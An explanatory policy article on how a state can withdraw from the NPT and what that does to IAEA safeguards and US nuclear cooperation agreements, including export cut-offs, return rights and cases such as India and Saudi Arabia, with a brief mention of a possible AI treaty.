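# Nuclear cooperation agreements and withdrawal from the NPT, and whether an AI treaty could use the same penalty

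## What does the NPT ask of its members, and how can a state leave?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

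Many countries that run nuclear reactors buy the reactors, the fuel or both from abroad. Sellers generally expect a buyer to belong to the NPT, or at least to accept the inspections that go with it, so a state that leaves puts its supply at risk. The strength of this penalty also matters for a future treaty on artificial intelligence, which might try to keep its members in a similar way, through access to advanced chips and models. When a buyer leaves the NPT, most nuclear supply agreements give the supplier a right, or sometimes a duty, to stop supply, and the supplier's government can usually waive the duty. Most agreements do not end automatically, though accounts of the penalty often get this wrong.

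### The bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even if it has tested a device since, as India did in 1974.

Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, reprinted by the International Peace Institute, non-nuclear-weapon parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon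 state unless the material comes under safeguards. This rule covers exports to states outside the treaty.

Inspection is needed because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, against about 0.7 per cent in nature. Enrichment plants raise that share, and the same kind of plant can raise it to the 90 per cent or so that counts as weapons grade. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) cites IAEA figures showing that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is technically a short step from weapons grade. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel to make either new fuel or a bomb. A country that buys its fuel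 and has neither kind of plant is therefore some way from a weapon, even if it owns several large reactors.

What the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return stands mainly in Article IV. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. (Under Article VI all parties also undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, and many non-nuclear-weapon states regard the nuclear powers' record there as a broken promise.)

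States have long disagreed about how much Article IV promises. Many developing countries read it as entitling them to every part of the fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) argues that the article gives no state a right to any particular technology and does not oblige states to transfer technology they have. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, so this is a supplier's reading, but the drafting record supports it. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, and the negotiators did not adopt them. However, the treaty does not forbid members to enrich or reprocess for peaceful purposes under safeguards, as American officials told other governments at the time.

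The NPT does not guarantee any state a reactor. A member can cite Article IV when it asks to buy one, and a state that leaves the treaty loses that argument, but in both cases supply depends on contracts, export licences and agreements between governments.

### Leaving under Article X

Withdrawal is lawful, and the procedure is brief:

1. The state decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject matter of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests.
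2. It writes a notice that includes a statement of those events.
3. It sends the notice to all the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council.
4. It waits three months. Until they are up it is still a member, with all of a member's obligations.

A state does not need anyone's approval to withdraw. The NPT's drafters took the "extraordinary events" test and the three-month notice period from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, as Nielsen and Simpson (2004) showed in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* by comparing the two texts. The drafters added the requirements for a written statement and notice to the Security Council.

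The drafters left "extraordinary events" vague on purpose. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to define its limits in advance, and some of the states they most wanted to sign were wary of a permanent commitment. West Germany and Italy worried about what would happen to them if NATO dissolved. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal. Egypt wanted to allow withdrawal only if a party broke the treaty or an outside state supplied someone with nuclear weapons. Nigeria wanted a broader clause that would have covered "important international developments" generally. Neither proposal was adopted.

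Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argued that no one can overrule a state that says its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Each party may withdraw "if it decides" that events have jeopardized those interests, and its notice need list only the events that it "regards" as having done so. On this view, the only limit is good faith, the general duty to act sincerely and without pretext. A late or incomplete notice would be a breach of procedure for which the state remained answerable after leaving, but it would not undo the withdrawal.

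Joyner's view also has a precedent in the United States' 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under an almost identical clause. President Bush cited a changed world and the threat of terrorist or rogue-state missiles, but did not name a specific event of the kind the clause seems to require. No government, including Russia's, challenged the legal validity of his reasons. Stronger support comes from a 2007 working paper in which the United States, while proposing ways to deter withdrawal, conceded that the NPT conveys "no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect" when the reasons are frivolous or improper.

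The opposing case comes largely from people who negotiated the treaty, including George Bunn, a member of the US delegation. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander 2005) starts from the two additions to the test-ban wording. Brazil objected during the talks that these additions would restrict withdrawal. The Soviet delegate answered that the treaty's effectiveness was bound to be related to the powers of the Security Council, the body with primary responsibility for international peace. Bunn and Rhinelander concluded from this exchange that the parties had in effect asked the Council to police withdrawals. The three months' notice gives the Council time to consult, investigate and negotiate. They argued that if it finds a threat to the peace, it may delay or block the withdrawal, impose sanctions, or order the state to give up nuclear material and equipment it acquired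 as a member. Timerbaev, who also negotiated the treaty, joined Bunn in calling the right to withdraw "qualified" (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

Separating the treaty from the United Nations Charter resolves some of this disagreement. On the treaty, Joyner has the stronger argument, because a duty to notify the Council is not a duty to ask its permission. Nielsen and Simpson, who studied the drafting history and had no obvious stake in the answer, concluded that the Council may review and judge a state's grounds for withdrawing but has no veto. A German proposal of 2004 also supports this reading. Germany asked the parties to agree that a state in breach of the treaty, or even accused of a breach, could not use the right to withdraw. Germany would have had little reason to ask for this if Article X already contained the limit, and the parties did not agree to it.

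Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can give binding orders to any UN member whose conduct threatens the peace, even one that never signed the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander are therefore probably right about what the Council could do, though its power to do so comes mainly from the Charter rather than Article X. The Council can act only if a majority agrees and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. It did nothing when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Other parties to the treaty still do not recognise that withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

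The parties have not settled the matter since. Eleven of them still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among their concerns in the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). In May 2026, the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

Iran may be the next state to test Article X. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Iran had a "fairly straightforward case" for invoking the article. In September 2026, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, told Al Jazeera that the government had not decided whether to withdraw and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Members of parliament were still arguing about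 withdrawal two months later, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### What happens to the inspections

Article III requires full-scope safeguards, also called comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA negotiates a separate agreement with each state, based on a standard model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under the model's first paragraph, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its own territory or anywhere else under its control. The safeguards cover both imported material and material from the state's own mines, but not the mining itself.

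The system works like an audit. The state divides its facilities into areas and records the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in each one. IAEA inspectors check these records against their own measurements, supported by containment and surveillance measures such as seals and cameras. The agency then states how much material in each area is unaccounted for over a given period. The aim is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in good time, and to deter states from attempting it through the risk of early discovery.

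Item-specific safeguards are older and narrower. Their model, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, dates from the 1960s and is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Inspectors follow only particular things: material supplied under safeguards, material used or produced in a supplied reactor, and anything produced from material already under safeguards. Plutonium from imported fuel therefore stays under inspection, as does whatever the state later makes with it. But a reactor that the state builds itself and loads with its own uranium is not covered unless the state volunteers it. A country can therefore lawfully have an inspected power station and an uninspected plutonium plant a few miles apart. India, Israel and Pakistan all have item-specific safeguards.

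The two kinds of agreement also end differently. Under paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153, the agreement should "remain in force as long as the State is party" to the NPT. The IAEA's right to inspect under an agreement on this model therefore expires on the day the state's withdrawal takes effect, with no decision required and no waiver available. Under the item-specific model, the end of safeguards does not depend on NPT membership. Safeguards on material end when, for example, it goes back to the supplier, the state has used it up or put equivalent material under inspection in its place, or the agreement itself expires.

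A state that leaves the NPT might still be subject to some inspections. Many states had item-specific agreements before they joined, and under paragraph 24 of INFCIRC/153 a state could choose to have those suspended while its full-scope agreement was in force. The natural reading is that an old agreement that has not expired would resume when the full-scope one lapses. The state could also offer the IAEA a new agreement. Either way, inspectors would probably see only part of what they saw before, and they could lose access to an enrichment plant that the state had built itself.

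A member can shut inspectors out without leaving the treaty, as Iran did when it suspended their access by law in July 2025. Iranian officials say this suspends the country's safeguards agreement but does not end it. However, the agreement stays in force as long as Iran is a party to the NPT. The IAEA's governing board can find that the agency cannot verify where Iran's nuclear material has gone, and report that to the Security Council. Once a withdrawal took effect, Iran would no longer have a full-scope safeguards agreement to violate.

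Many suppliers export reactors and fuel only to states with full-scope safeguards. A state that leaves the NPT stops meeting that condition on the day it leaves, whether or not the supplier's rules mention the treaty. US law also requires a cooperation agreement, known as a Section 123 agreement, before major nuclear exports, and the United States writes conditions on safeguards into these agreements. Inspections lapse automatically when a state leaves, but a supplier's government still has to decide to stop the fuel.

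## What does leaving the NPT do to a US nuclear cooperation agreement?

Congress settled most of this question in advance in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as amended. The Act allows American companies to export reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only while IAEA safeguards cover the state's whole peaceful nuclear programme. Once a departing state's safeguards lapse, new exports must stop unless the president intervenes. The cooperation agreement itself remains in force, and the buyer is still bound by most of its promises to the United States about items it has already received.

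### What a Section 123 agreement contains

Trade in reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel requires an agreement under Section 123 of the Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from the research service of the US Congress, describes such an agreement as a framework that authorises trade but does not guarantee it. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also licenses American reactors, issues the export licences for reactors and fuel. The United States has more than 20 of these agreements with individual governments, plus one with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and one with the IAEA. Most run for 30 years. Iran and North Korea have no such agreement, so neither has any major American nuclear supply to lose.

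Section 123 requires nine terms in a cooperation agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state. Several of them mention "special nuclear material", which means plutonium and enriched uranium.

1. Safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on special nuclear material made with it, for as long as the buyer has it.
2. As a condition of continued supply, IAEA safeguards cover all nuclear material in all the buyer's peaceful activities.
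3. The buyer will not use supplied items for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand supplied items back if the buyer detonates a nuclear device or "terminates or abrogates" an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards.
5. The buyer will not pass items on to anyone else without American consent.
6. The buyer will keep the material physically secure.
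7. The buyer will not enrich or reprocess the material without American approval.
8. The buyer will store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in places the United States has approved.
9. All these terms also apply to any material or plant that the buyer makes with sensitive American technology.

Seven of the nine are guarantees that the buyer gives. The second is different, because the statute frames it as a condition of supply. If a state lets its full-scope safeguards lapse, it loses its claim to further exports, but on this wording it has not necessarily broken a promise to the United States. (The two governments can of course write a stricter promise into their own agreement.)

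Congress reviews each proposed agreement in two stages. The president first consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days, and then Congress as a whole has another 60. Both periods are counted in days of "continuous session", which include weekends but not longer adjournments that both houses have agreed to. If Congress ends its final session before the count is complete, it starts again when Congress reconvenes. An ordinary agreement can enter into force after the 90 days unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses.

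The president may also exempt a proposed agreement from any of the nine terms if he or she decides that the term would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or would otherwise jeopardise the common defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force has such an exemption, although Congress passed a special law in 2006 to allow trade with India, which has no full-scope safeguards.

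Congress added the second term in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, four years after India's first nuclear test. The Act amended Section 123 to require full-scope safeguards in new agreements, and it created Section 128, which applies the same condition to exports. Without Section 128, a buyer with an older agreement could have kept receiving fuel on the older terms. A third provision, Section 129, lists conduct that ends exports.

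### From the notice of withdrawal to the end of exports

A non-nuclear-weapon state with a Section 123 agreement must give three months' notice to leave the NPT under Article X. During that period it still meets the full-scope safeguards condition, so US exports to it remain lawful.

They are not assured, though. Before the NRC issues a licence, the executive branch has to judge that the export will "not be inimical to the common defense and security". The secretary of state makes this judgement under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures* (Section 126 of the Act). A worried administration could therefore hold up licences from the day of the notice, well before it has to, or a friendly one could let the buyer take delivery of fuel while it still qualifies.

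When the withdrawal takes effect, the state's full-scope safeguards agreement expires. The state then no longer meets the safeguards condition in its Section 123 agreement or the one in Section 128, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Additional export criterion and procedures*. Section 128 forbids exports of uranium, plutonium, reactors, fuel-cycle plants and sensitive nuclear technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state "unless IAEA safeguards are maintained" on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The condition applies at the time of export, so a licence issued the year before does not make a later shipment legal. The NRC must refuse new licences, and no official needs to find that the state has done anything wrong.

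The president has two ways round this. If the NRC concludes that an export fails the legal criteria, the president may still authorise it by executive order after deciding that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defence. Section 128 also has its own waiver, which the president can use by notifying Congress that the state has adopted full-scope safeguards or made significant progress towards them. The president can also notify Congress that American foreign policy interests require reconsideration, which is a very broad ground.

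Section 129 comes in separately, and only if the president makes a formal finding about the state's conduct.

| Provision | Who acts when a state leaves | How the president can keep exports going | What Congress can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 126: judgement on each export | The secretary of state judges whether it is "inimical" | By supporting a favourable judgement | Pass new legislation |
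| Section 128: full-scope safeguards at the time of export | The NRC refuses the licence | By executive order under Section 126, or by Section 128's own waiver | Object within 60 days of continuous session |
| Section 129: exports end because of conduct | The president makes a finding | By making no finding, or by making one and waiving the result | Object to a waiver within 60 days of continuous session |
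| Section 123, fourth term: return of supplied items | The US government chooses whether to ask | By not asking | Pass new legislation |

A president determined to keep supplying a state outside the NPT could probably do so with the support of just over a third of one house of Congress. For exports that fail the Section 128 condition, the Act lets the two houses block the president by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. But Kerr and Nikitin describe such a resolution as "arguably unconstitutional" after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. A joint resolution would be legally safer, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

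The law therefore requires the US to stop nuclear exports, but the president can waive that requirement. This is stronger than a mere right to stop them, because exports stay blocked unless the president publicly decides to let them continue and sends Congress the reasons.

Withdrawal from the NPT does not itself trigger any of these provisions. US law instead penalises the loss of inspections, which usually follows withdrawal. Section 127, the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, requires supplied items to be under the safeguards that Article III(2) of the NPT calls for. The executive branch may also consider whether an export would encourage the buyer to adhere to the treaty.

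A state that left the NPT and brought a new full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force the same day would still meet Section 128. Brazil is an imperfect precedent. It signed its current agreement with the United States in October 1997, eleven months before it joined the NPT, and it already had full-scope safeguards under a 1991 agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. But the American agreement came into force only in 1999, after Brazil had joined the NPT, and Brazil was moving towards the treaty when it signed. A state leaving the treaty would have less reason to accept full-scope safeguards. A state can also stay in the NPT and still lose American supply by violating its safeguards agreement.

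### Does a lawful exit "terminate" safeguards?

Section 129, the U.S. Code's *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, stops nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that the president finds has, after 10 March 1978, detonated a nuclear device, "terminated or abrogated IAEA safeguards", or materially violated a safeguards agreement. The same applies if the president finds that the state has, after that date, engaged in activities of direct significance for making nuclear explosives without sufficient progress towards ending them.

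If a state withdraws from the NPT exactly as Article X requires and its safeguards agreement then expires, it has not tested a nuclear device or violated anything. It is less clear whether the state has "terminated" safeguards.

The withdrawing state could argue that it left only the NPT, and that its safeguards agreement then expired as both sides had agreed it would when they signed it. The other items in Section 129's list mostly describe misconduct. Section 128 requires that safeguards be "maintained", which covers their ending for any reason. Congress could have used the same wording in Section 129, or named withdrawal from the NPT, but did neither.

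There is a better case that "terminated" also covers lawful endings. "Abrogated" already covers a state that repudiates its safeguards, and material violation is listed separately, so "terminated" would add almost nothing if it covered only unlawful endings. In treaty law the word does not imply wrongdoing, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses "termination" for a treaty that ends under its own provisions. The withdrawing state also knowingly causes the inspections to end, because its notice of withdrawal is the only thing that ends them.

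A lawful exit that ended all inspections would probably meet Section 129's condition that "IAEA safeguards" end. The argument is weaker if some inspections continue, for instance because an older item-specific agreement comes back into effect, since a president could reasonably find that safeguards had shrunk without ending. The return right in Section 123 depends instead on the end of "an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards", so the two provisions might not apply in all the same cases.

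In practice the president decides whether a departing state has terminated its safeguards, and Section 129 sets no deadline for that finding. A president who thinks the state has done so but would rather not act can delay the finding.

A Section 129 finding adds little for reactors and fuel, because Section 128 has already stopped those exports. It matters more for spare parts. The NRC can license some reactor components without a Section 123 agreement if the buyer accepts safeguards on the components themselves, promises not to use them for explosives and agrees not to pass them on without consent. A state with item-specific safeguards might still qualify. But once the president has made the finding, the NRC's rule in the eCFR, *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, bars licences for all nuclear equipment and material except byproduct material, which includes many medical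 isotopes. For a country trying to keep an American-designed reactor running, losing parts could eventually be as serious as losing fuel.

A third set of rules, the Part 810 regulations, covers much technical help, including exports of reactor designs, training and operating information. The secretary of energy can authorise these exports without a Section 123 agreement, but must find that the activity is not inimical to American interests. One factor in that finding is whether the buyer's country has an agreement in force. Leaving the NPT would not end a state's agreement, so this factor would still count in its favour.

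### What outlasts the exports

A Section 123 agreement stays in force until it expires or a government ends it. The buyer's guarantee to keep safeguards on supplied items is meant to last longer. It applies "irrespective of the duration of other provisions" and still holds if either side suspends or terminates the agreement for any reason.

If a country received an American reactor, ran it for five years and then left the NPT, the NRC would stop licensing fuel for it. The country would still have to accept safeguards on the reactor, the fuel in it and the plutonium forming in that fuel. But the IAEA's right to inspect under the full-scope agreement would have expired, so the inspections would need another legal basis. Supply agreements commonly provide one through fallback safeguards, under which inspections of the supplied items continue by another arrangement with the IAEA or directly between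 the two governments.

The statute sets no end date for the promise of peaceful use either. It expressly requires only safeguards to continue after an agreement ends, but agreements usually also preserve the peaceful-use promise and the requirement for American consent to enrichment, reprocessing and transfers. A state that used plutonium from an American-supplied reactor in a weapon would therefore break its promise to the United States even after lawfully leaving the NPT.

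These obligations attach to the supplied items, which is their main limit. They would not cover a centrifuge plant that the country had built itself and ran on its own uranium, unless the plant used sensitive American technology. The surviving obligations could therefore fail to cover the plant most useful for a weapons programme.

Stopping supply also gives the buyer less reason to keep its remaining promises, because the United States has then already used the main penalty in the agreement. This may be one reason for the waivers. A president could let some fuel shipments continue in exchange for continued access to the reactor, and save the full cut-off for a worse breach.

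### Three agreements with the same core

The agreements with the United Arab Emirates (2009) and South Korea (2015) and the new one with Saudi Arabia are all ordinary, non-exempt agreements. Each must therefore make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply and let the United States demand its items back if the buyer terminates or abrogates a safeguards agreement. Section 123 does not require any of them to list withdrawal from the NPT as a ground for ending cooperation, and the cut-off does not depend on such a clause.

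The three agreements differ more in how much a cut-off would hurt. The Emirates made a binding commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010. A country without enrichment has to buy all its enriched fuel from abroad for as long as its reactors run. South Korea did not accept such a ban. Its agreement runs for 20 years and then renews every five years, and it includes a process that may lead to South Korea enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

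Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment. Under the agreement that the two energy ministers signed on 20 and 22 July 2026, the governments will carry out a two-year joint study, after which the United States may agree in writing to enrichment in the kingdom. The initial limit is 5 per cent uranium-235. It could rise to 20 per cent after a second study, and reaching that level takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. American staff might run any plant that opens, with Saudi staff barred from entering, but the plant would still be on Saudi soil after a cut-off. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize it if relations broke down.

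Saudi Arabia is a plausible case of withdrawal. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible", which it could not lawfully do as a member of the NPT. Saudi Arabia signed its safeguards agreement in 2005. That agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), is titled as one "in connection with" the NPT. If its duration follows the standard model, it would expire on the day Saudi Arabia left the treaty, and Section 128 would stop American exports from that day.

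The two governments also signed a bilateral safeguards agreement, which they want the IAEA to carry out. It replaces the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to full-scope safeguards that lets inspectors follow up signs of undeclared activity anywhere in a country. (Since 2020 US law has in effect required the protocol for new partners, but the president can bypass it by sending Congress a report and waiting 90 days, as Trump did starting in November 2025.) The bilateral agreement covers only sites where the two countries cooperate on nuclear work, so even if it continued after a Saudi withdrawal, inspectors would see little beyond what the United States had helped to build.

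*What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, finds that the published text of the agreement appears to include every term the Act requires. Its contributors disagree about how much control the agreement would give the United States. One considers the remedies for a violation weak, especially the right to ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment. Another thinks the United States would have an effective veto over enrichment and reprocessing, largely because the agreement ties Saudi Arabia to American suppliers.

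That tie could matter a good deal for the penalty, because a buyer with only one supplier has no alternative when that supplier stops. But the tie may be looser than it sounds, because the agreement commits Saudi Arabia to "qualified suppliers", which can include any company that both governments accept in writing. Before the deal, Saudi Arabia had asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors, and the Arms Control Association presumes that the kingdom's existing cooperation with other countries will continue. Two confidential side letters may contain the details.

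Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. The 90-day count includes only days of continuous session, so it runs past 22 November, when 90 calendar days would have ended. On 3 December, *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, put the expected entry into force later that month. If the present Congress adjourned for good before the count was complete, the 90 days would start again under the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses after winning the November elections.

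Saudi Arabia might not get any reactors even if its agreement enters into force. China's first agreement with the United States dates from 1985, but Congress approved it on condition that no licences be issued until the president had certified China's peaceful intentions and reported on its non-proliferation policies. President Clinton did so in January 1998, and trade under the agreement became possible that March. The new Congress could try to impose similar conditions on Saudi Arabia, although Trump could veto the bill.

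On 23 July Trump added a condition, posting that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, noted that Saudi Arabia had not responded. The agreement Trump submitted to Congress contains no reference to the accords. Gardner (2026), in *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, reported a day after the submission that Trump was still demanding that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel, and White House officials have since maintained that cooperation will go ahead only if it does.

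The president probably can insist on it, because the agreement only authorises trade and his administration decides on each export licence. That discretion would let a president keep supplying a state outside the NPT, but it also lets this one refuse a state that has stayed in the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards. The possibility of refusal weakens the penalty for leaving, because a threat to cut off supply works best on a government that expects to be supplied if it stays.

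## Can a supplier take back what it has delivered?

The United States can demand its nuclear exports back in certain cases, but there appears to be no public record of it doing so under a Section 123 agreement. Much of what a supplier delivers would also be impractical to return. Once a reactor is running, the right mainly lets the United States claim a say in what happens to the spent fuel.

### What the United States may ask for

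The return right in Section 123, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, covers both the items that the United States shipped and the special nuclear material that the buyer produced with them. If a country ran Russian uranium through an American reactor, the United States could claim the plutonium in the spent fuel, because American equipment produced it.

The right to demand return arises only if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends an IAEA safeguards agreement. If a state's inspections lapsed because it left the NPT, it could deny that it had "terminated" them, as it could under Section 129, and meanwhile the material would stay on its territory. Cheating does not trigger the right, so a state that hid a plant from inspectors but kept its safeguards agreement in force could lose future supply without having to return anything, unless its own agreement with the United States went further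 than the Act requires.

The Act sets no deadline, price or method for a return, and no penalty for refusing. Nicholas Burns, the US under secretary of state, told an Indian newspaper in 2007 that the right to demand a return "is a choice; it is not automatic", according to a Carnegie Endowment chart of official statements. If a president asks and the buyer refuses, the United States can complain that the buyer broke its promise, but the material is still in the buyer's country.

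### What could go home

Fresh fuel is the easiest thing to return because low-enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive before it goes into a reactor. In the late 1970s, the United States sent a year's supply to India by air because the Tarapur power station was running short. Fuel could be returned by air too, but a government planning to leave the NPT would have good reason to load its fresh fuel into reactors before withdrawing.

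Spent fuel is much harder to take back. It is intensely radioactive, so it has to cool in a pool and then travel in heavily shielded casks, and some country has to accept it. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told a U.S. Senate (1980) hearing that American officials had looked into taking back Tarapur's spent fuel about two years earlier. He said they dropped the idea because there were too few shipping casks and, he supposed, because storing foreign spent fuel in the United States would be difficult. Congress has since added another obstacle. Its 2006 law on nuclear trade with India (govinfo) makes it American policy that spent fuel from India's civilian reactors should not come to the United States without congressional review.

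Returns work better when the supplier builds them into the sale. In *Saving the NPT and the Nonproliferation Regime*, Goldschmidt (2008) told a committee of the House of Representatives that Russia would deliver fuel to Iran's Bushehr reactor only if Iran committed to sending the spent fuel back. The plutonium in spent fuel then leaves the country regularly while the two governments are still on reasonable terms, so there is less to recover if relations break down. At the time, Goldschmidt knew of no country except Russia that had changed its law to allow such returns.

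A reactor that has run for several years cannot practically be moved. Neutrons have made its steel pressure vessel radioactive, and the building was constructed around it. The buyer could dismantle the plant over many years, but the supplier would get back radioactive scrap. Some smaller equipment, such as unused control rods or pumps, could be shipped back.

Nobody can return know-how, and the Act does not ask for it. The buyer's promise of peaceful use extends to "sensitive nuclear technology", but the return right covers only materials and equipment. This omission can matter, as Canada learned after it built two reactors in Rajasthan. India copied the design at Madras, where the first reactor started up in 1983. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (Milhollin, 1987) recounts that the agreement with Canada did not forbid copying, so India could call the Madras reactors its own and their plutonium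 unrestricted.

A supplier may also have trouble showing which material came from it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water. The State Department later said that India had mixed this water with its own, and that no one could establish the plutonium's origin "conclusively". Milhollin disagreed. He calculated that, at normal rates of loss, India would have had to replace only about one of the reactor's 19 tonnes of heavy water in 23 years, so nearly all the American water was still there unless India had deliberately removed it.

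### Inspection as the second-best remedy

If the material cannot leave, the supplier can at least try to keep it under inspection through fallback safeguards.

Goldschmidt, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed that suppliers require an item-specific agreement with the IAEA for every facility that uses their exports. It would lie dormant while full-scope safeguards applied and take effect only if the state withdrew. He thought this particularly important for enrichment and reprocessing plants. The great advantage is that the state has already signed, so no one has to negotiate with a government that has just walked out. (Goldschmidt also wanted a standing Security Council rule that would freeze and remove supplied items if a state left after violating its safeguards. In 2009 the Council went only as far as encouraging suppliers to demand return rights.)

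Alternatively, the supplier can send its own inspectors. The 1963 agreement between India and the United States on the Tarapur power station gave American staff access to the station and to any Indian plant handling the station's fuel. They could take their own measurements, and India had to send monthly reports. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) sets out both governments' obligations. When the IAEA took over the inspections in 1971, the United States suspended its inspection rights only for items subject to the IAEA's agreement. If the IAEA had stopped inspecting while the 1963 agreement was still in force, the United States could presumably have regained those rights.

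Inspectors can detect that material is missing, but they cannot prevent a government from taking it. Milhollin pointed out that a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb material in one to three weeks, whereas the IAEA's governing board might not reach a decision until six months after the agency discovered a loss. Plutonium still inside spent fuel is less of a worry because the state would need several months to extract it. Fallback safeguards could therefore give useful warning about spent fuel but very little about plutonium that the state has already separated.

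### Article 14 of the US-India agreement

India was never a member of the NPT, so its agreement with the United States does not show what happens when a state withdraws. It does show how expensive a strong buyer can make the return right. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) contains the full text, which entered into force in December 2008. Suppose India tested a nuclear device and the United States wanted its exports back. Under Article 14, it would have to do the following:

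1. Give one year's written notice that it is ending the agreement, with its reasons.
2. Consult India. The two governments must consider whether India acted out of "serious concern about a changed security environment" or in response to similar actions by other states. India could make that argument if it tested after Pakistan or China did.
3. Decide that the talks cannot settle the matter. It may then stop cooperating before the year is up.
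4. Send India a list of the items it wants, no later than the day the agreement ends.
5. Consult India again about the return itself, with special consideration for keeping India's reactors running.
6. Agree with India on quantities, methods and compensation, and then pay before anything leaves. The price is fair market value plus the costs that the removal causes.
7. Satisfy itself, together with India, that the transport will be safe.

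If the United States cites a violation as its reason, the violation counts as material only if it meets the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If the violation concerns safeguards, "a crucial factor" is whether the IAEA's board has found India in non-compliance.

The text does not list the events that allow a return, so critics in the two countries drew opposite conclusions. Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, complained that India had conceded an "unfettered" right. On paper he was largely correct, since the United States can end the agreement for any reason it is willing to state, and a return can follow. Critics in Washington worried that the right might be too weak. The US government answered that Article 14 provides "a clear right" in all the circumstances the Atomic Energy Act requires, including a nuclear test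 (quoted in a later version of the Carnegie Endowment chart).

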